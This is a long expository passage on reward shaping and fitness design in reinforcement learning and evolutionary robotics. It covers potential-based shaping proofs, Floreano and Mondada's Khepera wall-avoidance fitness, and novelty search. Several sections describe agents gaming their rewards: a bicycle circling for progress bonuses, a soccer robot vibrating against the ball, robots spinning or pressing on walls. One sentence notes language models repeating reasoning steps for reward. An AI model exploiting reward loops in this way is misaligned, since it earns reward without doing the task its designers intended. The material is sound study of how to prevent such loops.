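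The effect appears in a small example where a cart moves clockwise around a track with four stops and has to leave through an exit at one of them. When the cart is at the exit, the trainer gives it +1 if it leaves, which ends the episode. If it passes the exit, the trainer gives it −1, then praise worth +1 for each of the three moves that bring it back. These rewards seem reasonable, since the trainer praises every move toward the exit and punishes the one that misses it.

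Leaving has a return of 1, whatever the discount factor. Going around forever has a return of

G = (−1 + γ + γ² + γ³) / (1 − γ⁴)

The top of the fraction is the value of one lap, and dividing by 1 − γ⁴ adds up all the laps that follow.

| Discount factor γ | Return for leaving | Return for circling forever | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Leave |
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.75 | Leave |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.18 | Circle |
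| 0.99 | 1 | 49.24 | Circle |

The better choice switches from leaving to circling at a discount factor of about 0.74. Above that, a better learning algorithm only makes the cart more likely to circle. At γ = 0.99, a bonus for leaving would have to be larger than 49 to change the result, and a trainer with one button for +1 and another for −1 can't give it. A penalty of −3 for passing the exit would work, because the rewards for a full lap would then add up to zero before discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell had proved a general version of that idea in 1999. People who train an agent by feel have no reason to add up the rewards for each lap, and their tendency toward praise raises the total.

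Dorigo and Colombetti had avoided the loop much earlier. According to a survey, *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), they set the discount factor to zero in their 1994 work, so that each signal counted only as a judgment of the move just made. In the example, the cart at the exit would then leave, because leaving earns +1, passing earns −1, and any praise available on the next lap doesn't count.

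### What a judgment of the latest action gives up

An agent that treats each signal as a judgment of its latest action leaves all the planning to the trainer. If a move looks good but leads to a dead end three steps later, the trainer has to foresee the dead end, because the agent won't work backward from it. The agent also can't find a better route to the goal than the trainer would have approved, except by accident. The Tetris results fit this description. Human trainers very quickly taught the agent to play decently, but it then had no reward that could improve its play further.

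Caironi and Dorigo (1997) tried to get both advantages by adding a trainer's immediate rewards to the delayed reward for reaching a goal. They proposed that an agent could learn much faster by Q-learning with these extra rewards. But Q-learning passes credit back from later rewards to earlier actions, so if the trainer praises too freely, the loop becomes possible again. One remedy in the survey is to multiply the human reward by a weight that shrinks over time. The trainer's praise then speeds up early learning, while the task's own reward determines what the agent does in the end. This only works if the task has its own reward, which the designer often lacks.

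Knox and Stone looked for a way to let the agent plan ahead while still learning from human reward. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, they changed the task so that reaching the goal no longer ended it. Instead, the agent returned to a starting position and kept earning rewards. Suppose the cart in the example, after leaving, reappears at the first stop past the exit. It now repeatedly earns +1 for leaving and +1 for each of the next three moves. With γ = 0.99 its return is 100, about twice the 49.24 for going around without leaving. A high discount factor therefore no longer makes circling more rewarding than leaving, and agents in their experiments learned successfully with one.

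In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) found that mostly positive rewards could still cause trouble in continuing tasks when the agent updated its estimates mainly for states near its current position. A program can update every state evenly in a simple task, but a robot in a large environment can't. A likely explanation for the trouble is that praise raises the estimates for familiar places first, which gives the agent a reason to stay there before it has learned about other places.

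In each of these experiments, the trainer's feedback reflected the trainer's habits and blind spots as well as the task. The same problem has since arisen on a far larger scale in training language models from human ratings. Researchers can adapt the algorithm to how people give rewards, as Knox and Stone did, or try to change how people give them.

*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) describes an attempt to teach people to give rewards for a task in which a robot has to reach a target. Participants see a series of moves, propose a reward for each, and then see the ideal value as a bar on the screen. The lessons vary one thing at a time: the direction of the move, then the robot's distance from the target, then the size of the move. Participants discover that direction makes no difference to the reward, although most people would expect it to. In one example the robot reaches the target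 in a single large move and receives the lowest reward, −100, because the reward function discourages large moves, which could damage the robot. Someone just watching would probably have praised the move. The method can correct the habit of praising such moves only because its designers had already decided what the right reward was.

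## The bicycle that rode in circles and the proof that followed

A designer who writes the reward as a formula, rather than giving it by feel, can check in advance whether an agent could gain reward by repeating a loop. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, but their reward allowed such a loop, and the bicycle rode in circles near the start. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which extra rewards a designer can add to any task without changing the best behavior.

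### Learning to stay upright

The program had to learn to balance the bicycle before it could ride it anywhere. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article, described this part of the work. At each step the program received the bicycle's lean angle, the speed and acceleration of the lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight to the side. The simulated front fork was vertical, which simplified the equations but made the bicycle harder to ride.

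The program's only feedback was a punishment for falling. Over 40 training runs, it fell an average of about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. In one run, none of the first 151 trips was longer than seven meters. Punishing falls was enough for this task because an untrained rider falls on every trip and so gets feedback early and often. Randløv considered it a great advantage of reinforcement learning that the teacher doesn't need to know the right action, only which situations are good and which to avoid.

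The learning method was Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning. After each step it corrects its estimate using the action it will take next, whereas Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate. The number λ sets how far back a reward or punishment changes the estimates for recent choices. This helps when a fall follows several turns of the handlebars, any of which could have caused it.

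### The reward for riding toward the goal

In the harder task, the goal was 1,000 meters from the start. A beginner that falls within seven meters won't get there by chance, so it would have learned nothing from a reward for arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the bicycle for riding toward the goal, but they did not punish it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, and this behavior was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

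On one half of each lap the bicycle got closer to the goal and earned a reward, and on the other half it moved away without a penalty. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, a 188-meter lap, with a radius of 30 meters, would earn the reward for 60 meters of progress. Riding straight to the goal would earn the reward for 1,000 meters of progress and end the run. The circling bicycle would earn more than that after about 3.1 kilometers, whatever the radius of its circle.

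Until then the straight ride earns about three times as much per meter. Circling is therefore the better policy only for an agent that gives enough weight to distant rewards, and the published description doesn't show whether the agent had learned the best policy or just one that earned reward. Parr (2024) suggests in *Shaping*, a university lecture, that the risk of falling while turning toward the goal may be another factor. Parr also says the extra reward was for balancing, but Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it was for riding toward the goal.

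Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined task, using one neural network to balance the bicycle and another to steer it to the goal. In *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, Randløv (2000) then altered the simulated physics to make learning easier, much as Selfridge and colleagues had changed the length of the track in pole balancing. This kind of shaping doesn't need a bonus that the agent could collect repeatedly by riding in circles.

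The simplest way to stop the bicycle from gaining reward by riding in circles is to make the penalty for each meter away from the goal equal to the reward for each meter toward it. Matarić's graded progress rewards had come close to doing this.

### The soccer player that stayed at the ball

Lectures on shaping often pair the bicycle with a soccer-playing robot. In Parr's version, the designer wants the robot to score goals and adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball to touch it as often as possible and never tries to score. Parr gives no source, but the story is usually credited to David Andre and Astro Teller, who used genetic programming to evolve a team for the simulation league of the 1998 RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition.

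Andre and Teller's own paper on the team, *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), does not mention a vibrating player. The story probably first appeared in print in the 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, whose abstract refers to well-known "bugs" in shaping. Andre was also at Berkeley and could have told them about it directly. The story has no published reward function or results, so it is weaker evidence than the bicycle, whose designers reported the failure themselves.

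The fitness function that Andre and Teller did publish would have given a vibrating player very little credit. It had six parts, scaled so that each counted for more than all the less important parts combined. Getting nearer to the ball was worth about a thousandth of a point and kicking it about a hundredth, while a goal was worth at least a point. A win was worth 20 points more than a draw. The scores for nearing and kicking the ball also had upper limits, so a player could not raise them indefinitely by touching the ball repeatedly.

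The ranking could not help a team that never scored a goal, because the small scores then decided which teams reproduced. Andre and Teller limited this problem by first testing each team on an empty field, where it had to score within 30 seconds before it could play against opponents. They also gave the first generation crude routines for running to the ball and kicking it, which evolution could change. At the competition the team won one game, drew one and lost one, and 17 teams finished above it.

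### A road with four steps to the goal

An example adapted from Klassen's slides shows when a bonus for progress goes wrong. A bicycle starts on a short road, four steps from the goal. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step away from it.

A step forward now earns 2 and a step back costs 1, so moving forward and back nets +1 before discounting. The bicycle can ride straight to the goal, or it can shuttle between the first two stops forever. The returns are:

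Ride to the goal: 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 102γ³

Shuttle forever: (2 − γ) / (1 − γ²)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the direct ride is worth about 105 and the shuttle about 51. At 0.999, they are worth about 108 and 501. The shuttle becomes the better choice at a γ of roughly 0.995, where a reward 200 steps away still counts for more than a third of its value. A designer could test this reward at 0.99, see the bicycle reach the goal, and later cause the loop by raising γ to make the agent plan further ahead.

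The size of the bonus matters too. A bonus of 10 would make the shuttle the better choice even at a discount factor of 0.99. A bonus of 1 would make it the worse choice at any discount factor, because each pair of moves would lose more reward than it gained. The designer of a real task seldom knows all the loops and their penalties, and Parr notes that balancing rewards against one another is difficult in practice.

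### The shaping theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that doesn't need this balancing. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is typically higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that adding the reward F does not change which policies are best.

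The proof adds up the extra rewards over a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With the usual discounting, they are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. After T steps, what remains is

−Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)

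If the run goes on forever and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks to zero, provided the potentials have a limit on their size. If the run ends, the last term is zero as long as the designer gives terminal states, the ones that end a run, a potential of zero. In both cases the return with shaping, G′, is

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The starting state's potential does not depend on what the agent does next, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank. In an environment with chance events, the equation holds for every possible run and therefore for the average.

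The same sum also works for a run that starts in any state s with any action a. If Q(s, a) is the return that follows when the agent acts as well as possible afterward, then

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen reaches this result another way, by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q and rearranging the terms, which gives the equation that defines the best values for the shaped reward. Klassen also points out that the same shift applies under every policy, including suboptimal ones, so a policy that is 5 points below the best without shaping is still 5 points below it with shaping.

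### The road with a potential

On the four-step road, a natural potential is −3 times the number of steps left. The start then has a potential of −12, the next stops have −9, −6 and −3, and the goal has 0. With γ at 0.99, steps forward earn almost the same bonus as before (0.99 × (−9) + 12 = 3.09 for the first), but steps back now lose reward (0.99 × 12 − 9 = 2.88 for a return to the start).

| γ | Policy | Return without a bonus | Return with +3 for each step forward | Return with the potential |
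|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Ride to the goal | 93.09 | 104.91 | 105.09 |
| 0.99 | Shuttle forever | −100 | 50.75 | −88 |
| 0.999 | Ride to the goal | 95.71 | 107.69 | 107.71 |
| 0.999 | Shuttle forever | −1,000 | 500.75 | −988 |

The potential adds exactly 12 to each return because the starting potential is −12. The direct ride's return is nearly the same as it was with the simple bonus, but the shuttle's return is now strongly negative.

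With discounting, the extra rewards from one trip forward and back don't cancel exactly. At γ = 0.99 they come to 3.09 − 0.99 × 2.88, or about 0.24. Shuttling still gives no advantage, because its extra rewards total 12 over an endless run, and a bicycle that rides straight to the goal collects the same 12 in four steps.

### Choosing a useful potential

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one, so the designer still has to find one that speeds up learning. The best choice would be the return an agent can expect from each state when it acts as well as possible. On the road without discounting, these values are 96, 97, 98 and 99, with 0 at the goal. A step forward from the start then has a shaped reward of −1 + 97 − 96 = 0, and going back to the start has −1 + 96 − 97 = −2. The agent only needs to compare immediate rewards to choose the best move. But a designer who knew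 these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate.

Klassen's slides describe how Ng and colleagues made such estimates. In one test, an agent crossed a square grid to the opposite corner, with a reward of −1 for each step. Each move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues reasoned that a step toward the goal would make about 0.8 steps of progress on average, so they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and used the negative of the result as the potential. They also tested a potential half as large.

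In another test the agent had to collect four flags in order and then go to the goal, which made five subgoals. The potential was

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals reached so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of t. The state recorded which flags the agent had already collected, so it couldn't earn this bonus twice for the same flag. If the agent could somehow lose a flag, it would have to give the bonus back. A designer can use a potential to reward subgoals in this way, which would otherwise go against Sutton and Barto's advice. A chess program could get a bonus for being ahead in pieces, for example, as long as it lost the bonus along with the pieces and the potential returned to zero at the end of the game.

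### When other bonuses are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus can't be written as a difference of potentials, there is some environment in which it makes the agent prefer a policy that isn't best for the original task. Suppose, for example, that there is no discounting and a bonus adds a total of 1 for each lap of a certain loop. If the original reward for each lap is −0.5, the agent should avoid the loop, but the bonus raises the reward for each lap to 0.5.

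The converse applies when the designer doesn't know the environment's dynamics, the probability that each action leads to each next state. In that case, only a potential-based bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Other bonuses can still work in particular tasks. On the road, the simple bonus of 3 left the direct ride as the best policy at γ = 0.99, and a designer who knew the whole road could work this out and keep the bonus.

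*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes are safe when the dynamics are known. A change is safe exactly when the designer can assign a new value to each state so that every best action achieves that value on average, counting both the next reward and the discounted value of the next state, and every other action falls short. This condition permits many more changes than potentials do. For example, if an action has two possible results, the designer can raise the reward for one and lower it for the other, as long as the average stays the same. But to check the condition, the designer must know both the dynamics and the best actions, and a designer who needs a learning program usually doesn't.

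### A correct potential and a wrong reward

If the best policy under the original reward doesn't do the intended task, the guarantee means that it will still be the best policy after shaping. A potential would not help Sutton and Barto's maze robot, for example, because it would add the same amount to the return whether the robot escaped slowly or quickly. The designer has to change the original reward, for instance by adding a penalty for each step.

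This also limits what the theorem can do about reward hacking. It rules out loops that exist only because of the added rewards, such as the bicycle's circles or, much later, language models repeating reasoning steps because each step earned a reward. It doesn't help if the robot can earn the original reward by fooling a sensor.

The proof also requires a potential of 0 after a run ends. Suppose the bicycle on the road falls two steps short of the goal, which ends the run. Its potential there is −6, so the fall must come with a bonus of +6. A bicycle that rides on to the goal earns the same 6 from its remaining steps, ignoring discounting, so the fall has no advantage. If the designer removes the bonus because it looks like a reward for falling, the shaping total depends on where the run ends, and the guarantee no longer holds.

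Some useful advice is also hard to express as a potential. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) studied an agent on a 20-by-20 grid that had to reach the bottom right corner. The advice was a bonus of 1 for moving right or down and nothing for moving left or up. Added directly to the reward, this bonus would have had the same flaw as the bicycle's reward, because the agent could earn 1 by moving right and then left, ending up where it started.

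A 2015 method was meant to make such advice safe by having the agent learn a potential from it during training. Its inventors claimed that the best policy would stay the same if the learned potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof and showed in experiments that the agent could settle on a worse policy. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer made learning faster. They proposed instead to keep the advice out of the agent's reward and let it influence the choice of actions early in training, reducing that influence to zero over time.

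### Shaping as a choice of initial values

A potential has no effect on the best policy, but it does affect what the agent tries first. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for Q-learning this amounts to choosing the numbers in the table at the start. Imagine two learners. Learner A gets the shaping rewards. Learner B gets only the original rewards, but each entry in its table starts higher than A's by the potential of that state:

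Q_B(s, a) = Q_A(s, a) + Φ(s)

Now both learners take action a in state s, receive the reward r and arrive in s′. Q-learning changes each table in proportion to an error, the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate:

Error of A = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q_A(s′, a′) − Q_A(s, a)

Error of B = r + γ max Q_B(s′, a′) − Q_B(s, a)

Replacing Q_B with Q_A + Φ in the second line turns it into the first, so both entries change by the same amount and still differ by Φ(s) after this and every later step. The difference is the same for all actions in a state, so both learners rank the actions in the same order. If they choose by comparing estimates, as nearly all such methods do, they choose each action with the same probability. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa, including versions like the one Randløv and Alstrøm used, which pass credit back over several recent choices.

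When the estimates are stored in a table, a designer can thus leave the reward alone and add the potential to the initial estimates. This is close to Sutton and Barto's advice on where to put a designer's knowledge of how to win. It also gives another explanation of why a bad potential doesn't change the best policy, since experience can correct a wrong initial estimate.

The correction can take a long time. Wiewiora warns that in tasks with a goal, the time an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its estimates start too low. The time grows much more slowly if the estimates start too high and actions have fixed results, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to actions it has not tried.

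A potential based on distance can cause this kind of delay. If a wall blocks the way to the goal, the agent may have to move away from the goal to get around it, and each step away lowers its potential. The best policy still goes around the wall, but an agent that mostly follows its current estimates may spend a long time in front of it. Raising the potential of every nonterminal state by the same large amount would make the agent explore more, because it is equivalent to raising all the initial estimates.

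Wiewiora's advice to skip the shaping rewards works best when the program can list its states. The bicycle's angles and speeds vary continuously, and a program that only approximates its estimates may be unable to start with the values the designer wants. Shaping rewards may still help there, because they can use any function of the state.

### Use after 1999

Parr tells students that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping". But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), which tests shaping on a simulated running humanoid, reports that most successful robot learning had used direct bonuses without the guarantee. It adds that several studies had found that potentials speed up learning, but mostly on grids or in other small systems. Direct bonuses can work, as in the road example at a discount factor of 0.99, but someone has to check each time that the robot does the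 task.

Learning programs now also ride physical bicycles. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network in a detailed simulator to control one, with a reward that combined terms for balance, speed and steering. These terms describe the task itself, which is to stay upright, hold a given speed and steer as directed. By contrast, Randløv and Alstrøm's bonus rewarded progress toward a distant place, and the bicycle could earn it without arriving.

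## Evolving a robot to avoid walls: a fitness function built from repairs

Potential-based shaping doesn't help an evolutionary algorithm that uses only each robot's total score, because it doesn't change the ranking of robots that start in the same state. So designers who evolved robots had to rule out useless behavior in the fitness function. In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, a well-documented example, Floreano and Mondada (1994) evolved a controller that drove a small robot around a corridor without hitting the walls.

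### The robot, the corridor and the schedule

The robot was a Khepera, which is round, measures 55 millimeters across and weighs 70 grams. It has two wheels that can each turn in either direction, and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects, six on one side and two on the other. The corridor formed a closed loop in a box of about 80 by 50 centimeters and was 8 to 12 centimeters wide.

The controller was a neural network with one input for each sensor and one output for each wheel. The two outputs also fed back into the network at the next step, which gave it a short memory. Floreano and Mondada fixed this structure, and evolution changed only the connection strengths and output thresholds. A workstation connected to the robot by a cable ran the network and the evolutionary algorithm. Most researchers at the time evolved their controllers in simulators, but Floreano and Mondada tested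 every candidate on the physical robot.

Each generation had 80 controllers. Each controller drove the robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. The computer then ran the wheels at random speeds for 5 seconds, so that the next controller would not simply start in the good or bad position where the last one had stopped. At 29 seconds per controller, a generation took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations took 65 hours.

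### Three factors and three useless behaviors

The fitness function was

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

All three quantities run from 0 to 1, and the robot could measure them itself:

- V is the average speed of the two wheels, whichever way they turn.
- Δv is the difference between the wheel speeds, taking direction into account. It is 0 when the robot drives straight and 1 when the wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions.
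- i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, which is highest when the robot is right next to something.

The table below gives plausible values for four behaviors and shows what happens to their scores when the designer leaves out one factor.

| Behavior | V | Δv | i | Full score | Without V | Without 1 − √Δv | Without 1 − i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still, away from walls | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
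| Spinning on the spot | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Pressing against a wall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Driving around the corridor | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

With all three factors, only the driving robot scores above zero. Without V, standing still scores best. Without the factor for straightness, spinning does, and without the factor for obstacles, a robot can press against a wall with its wheels slipping and get the highest possible score. (If the wheels stalled, V would drop to zero and the trick would fail.)

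Multiplying the factors matters as much as choosing them. If the designer added them instead, driving would score 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.0, pressing against a wall would also score 2.0, and standing still and spinning would each score 1.9. A robot could then make up for failing completely on one factor by doing well on the other two.

The square root increases the penalty for small differences between the wheel speeds. A difference of 0.09 lowers the robot's score by 30%, but without the root it would lower it by only 9%. This penalizes driving in wide curves as well as spinning.

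Floreano and Urzelai (2000) write in *Evolutionary Robots* that nobody can derive a fitness function from a description of the desired behavior. Designers usually start with a function based on experience, try it, and modify it step by step. The 1994 paper presents its three factors together and does not say whether they came about this way, but each one works as such a repair.

### What evolved

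In the first generations, most of the robots spent their trials turning on the spot. The best ones drove straight ahead at about 2 millimeters per second, a fortieth of the robot's top speed, so they can't have scored more than 0.025. That was still more than the others scored, so selection could favor driving straight.

By about the 50th generation, the best robots drove smoothly around the corridor without touching the walls. After that only their speed improved, leveling off at 48 millimeters per second on clear stretches, although the robot could reach 80 and the fitness function rewarded speed. Continuing to generation 200 made no difference. Floreano and Mondada attribute this limit to the controller reading its sensors only once every 300 milliseconds. At top speed the robot would have covered 24 millimeters between readings, and in the narrowest parts of the corridor it had only 25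 millimeters to spare.

The robots also evolved a preferred direction of travel. The Khepera is round, and the fitness function gives the same score for driving in either direction, but in every run the robots evolved to drive with the six-sensor side ahead. Those that drove the other way got stuck in corners or failed to detect that they were scraping a wall, and they soon disappeared from the population. The later robots still used their two rear sensors to react to objects approaching from behind.

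The fitness function specified neither the speed limit nor the front, but both helped with the intended task. Floreano and Mondada also tested the best robots in conditions they had not evolved in. The robots avoided unfamiliar objects in new arenas and in sunlight, and the controllers worked in other Khepera bodies with slightly different sensors. A well-known hand-designed controller stops when sensors on its left and right detect an obstacle equally strongly, but the evolved network's short-term memory got the robot out of such situations.

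Floreano and Mondada wanted the robot to explore, but no factor in the score measured exploration. A robot that drove back and forth along a straight stretch would have kept Δv at zero and might have scored as well as one that went around the loop. They report no robot that did this. The robot's poor view to the rear may explain why, since it would have had to drive backward half the time.

In a follow-up, *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada removed the factor for straightness. This might have encouraged spinning, but they also gave the robot a simulated battery that ran down and a place to recharge it. A robot that recharged in time could keep scoring for longer. The robots learned to return to the charger periodically, although the fitness function did not reward this.

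### Three ways to compare fitness functions

Floreano and Urzelai proposed Fitness Space, a scheme that places a fitness function on three scales. Floreano and Stefano Nolfi also discuss these distinctions in their 2000 textbook on evolutionary robotics.

The first scale runs from functional to behavioral. A functional score measures how the controller works, and a behavioral score measures the effects of what it does. For a walking robot, a functional score might compare the rhythm of the signals to its legs with the rhythm the designer considers right, while a behavioral score might measure how far it walks. If a part wears out, the robot can go off course and still keep its functional score, as long as the signals have the right rhythm. To keep its behavioral score, it has to compensate for the damage, but a robot scored this way may learn to crawl instead of walk.

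The second scale, from external to internal, concerns whether the robot can measure its own score. An external score needs information that the robot doesn't have, such as its exact distance from an obstacle. An internal score uses only the robot's own sensors and clock. Floreano and Urzelai illustrate the difference with two robots that evolved as predator and prey. They scored the predator by how soon it touched the prey, which the robots could detect themselves. Other researchers had scored simulated predators by their distance from the prey. Floreano and Urzelai applied that measure to their own successful predators, which scored very low. The prey was faster, so the predators had stopped chasing it and waited by a wall until it came past. A designer who rewarded closeness would have selected against a good way to catch the prey.

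The third scale, from explicit to implicit, measures how many requirements the designer writes into the score. Floreano and Urzelai give an example near the implicit end in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*. A Khepera robot had to drive to one end of an arena to switch on a lamp at the other end, then wait under the lamp. Its score was the share of its 50-second trial spent under the lit lamp. It earned nothing for finding the switch, driving straight or avoiding walls, but evolution still produced robots that could do the whole sequence.

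The 1994 wall-avoidance function is internal and behavioral, because it uses only the robot's sensors and the movement of its wheels. It is more explicit than the lamp score, with three requirements instead of one. The straightness factor comes close to specifying how the robot should drive, which Sutton and Barto advised against.

According to Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics*, Nolfi and Floreano considered behavioral, internal and implicit fitness functions more suitable for adaptive robots because they restrict evolution less. Fewer restrictions can also leave more ways to score without doing the task. Floreano and Urzelai imagine a legged robot that scores points for running its motors and keeping its belly off the floor, and they expect that it might dance without getting very far.

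### How much of the solution was in the score

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys the field and sorts fitness functions by how much the designers had to know about the solution to write them. It defines seven classes and lists 53 projects, nearly all with physical robots, under six of them. It treats the remaining class, training data, as background.

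| Class | Prior knowledge in the score | Example | Projects listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Reproduce the recorded actions of a human driver | None |
| Behavioral | High | Turn when the front sensors detect something | 10 |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Score a simple skill first, then a harder one | 5 |
| Tailored | Moderate | Reach a light, with extra credit for facing it | 24 |
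| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Keep the score and make the arena harder | 2 |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Catch or escape from another evolving robot | 2 |
| Aggregate | Very low | Count the objects brought to the nest | 10 |

The survey and Fitness Space use the word "behavioral" differently. In the survey, a behavioral score measures how a robot acts rather than what it accomplishes. The distance a robot walks is behavioral in Fitness Space but aggregate in the survey. The wall-avoidance function is behavioral in both. It qualifies in Fitness Space because it measures movement, and in the survey because it doesn't measure whether the robot gets anywhere.

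Nelson and colleagues conclude that much of the research selected for solutions the researchers had already envisioned. In such an experiment, evolution mainly tunes a strategy that a person has chosen. Of the 53 projects, 34 used behavioral or tailored fitness functions.

This prior knowledge was often unnecessary. For each of the field's common tasks, Nelson and colleagues found robots that had evolved with an aggregate score or something close to one. In one 2001 project, a Lego robot learned in 20 generations to drive around a circuit with obstacles. Its score was the distance it travelled, measured by a separate free-turning wheel. The wheel doesn't turn when the robot stands still or is stuck against a wall, so this better measurement replaced two factors in the Khepera's formula. The robot could still have scored well by driving in circles.

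The survey can't show how often simple fitness functions fail, since researchers seldom publish experiments that produced no working robot. Few projects had compared several fitness functions on the same task. In one that did, researchers tried four for pushing a box, and all four produced reasonably competent robots. The tasks were also easy compared with what the field hoped to achieve. Even the most complex behaviors combined only three or four basic skills.

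### When every candidate scores zero

A score is more difficult to choose for harder tasks. If the designer describes the steps to success in detail, the robots will probably learn those steps and nothing better. If the score counts only success, all the robots in the first generation may get zero. Nolfi, writing for the European research consortium ERCIM, points out that selection cannot operate when this happens. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem, and it is the evolutionary version of a sparse reward that a robot never reaches by chance.

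Suppose that one random controller in 100,000 can do a task, and that all the others score zero. The Khepera's schedule of 80 controllers for 100 generations allows 8,000 tests in 65 hours. Until a controller succeeds, the algorithm chooses parents at random, so the chance of finding even one success in that time is about 8%. The wall-avoidance score avoided this problem because even a robot that moved forward at 2 millimeters per second scored above zero.

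One remedy is to keep the bare score and make the task easier at first. Nelson and colleagues describe a simulated project from 2000 in which a robot had to find a peg and carry it out of an arena. Its score depended only on how quickly it finished. For the first 100 generations, the robot started with the peg already in its gripper. For the next 400, the peg lay directly in front of it, and for the last 100, the robot started at a random position. The score didn't specify how to do the task, but the designers had to know one way of doing it to choose these stages.

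Competition can also make a task start easy and get harder, because the opponents begin as incompetent as the robot. Nolfi and Floreano's predators and prey became competent within about 25 generations. After that, their performance rose and fell in cycles instead of improving steadily, as each side adapted to the other. In another project, teams of robots earned points for winning a search game. When no controller in the population won a game, the program instead scored them on distance traveled, with penalties for getting stuck and for giving the motors impossible commands.

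### Selecting for new behavior

Joel Lehman, who later led the collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, and Kenneth Stanley proposed leaving the objective out of selection. They introduced their method, novelty search, in 2008 and tested it at length in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011). There they argue that a score for progress can lead evolution into a dead end if the robot first has to do something that looks like a step backward. They call such a score deceptive.

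The main example is a simulated robot in a maze, with six sensors that measure the distance to the walls and four that indicate the direction of the goal. The ordinary fitness function is a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal at the end of its trial. In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends come close to the goal, while the correct route initially leads away from it. A robot in a dead end can therefore score higher than one partway along the correct route.

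Novelty search replaces this score with a measure of how unusual the robot's behavior is. In the maze, the program describes a robot's behavior by the place where it ends up. It compares this place with those reached by the rest of the population and by an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time. The novelty of a robot x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbors in this collection:

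ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

The robots with the highest novelty reproduce, and the program adds those above a novelty threshold to the archive. The first robot to enter a dead end scores well, but later ones score lower as neighbors accumulate there, so selection starts to favor robots that end up elsewhere. The program separately checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only to decide when to stop the search.

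Lehman and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm throughout and changed only the score. For comparison, they also gave the robots random scores. The table shows how many runs found a robot that could reach the goal.

| Maze | Closeness to the goal | Random scores | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | Not reported | 5 of 100 |

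In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the ordinary score about 56,000. In the hard maze, the ordinary score did no better than random selection.

The robots ended up in dead ends because the search failed, much as an agent with a potential based on distance can spend a long time in front of a wall. Closeness to the goal is a sound score in the sense that a robot can get the maximum only by reaching it, so the robots were not reward hacking. Novelty search is a remedy for this kind of search failure, but like any other method, it would accept the wrong robot if the check for success were wrong.

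### Large spaces and the choice of a measure

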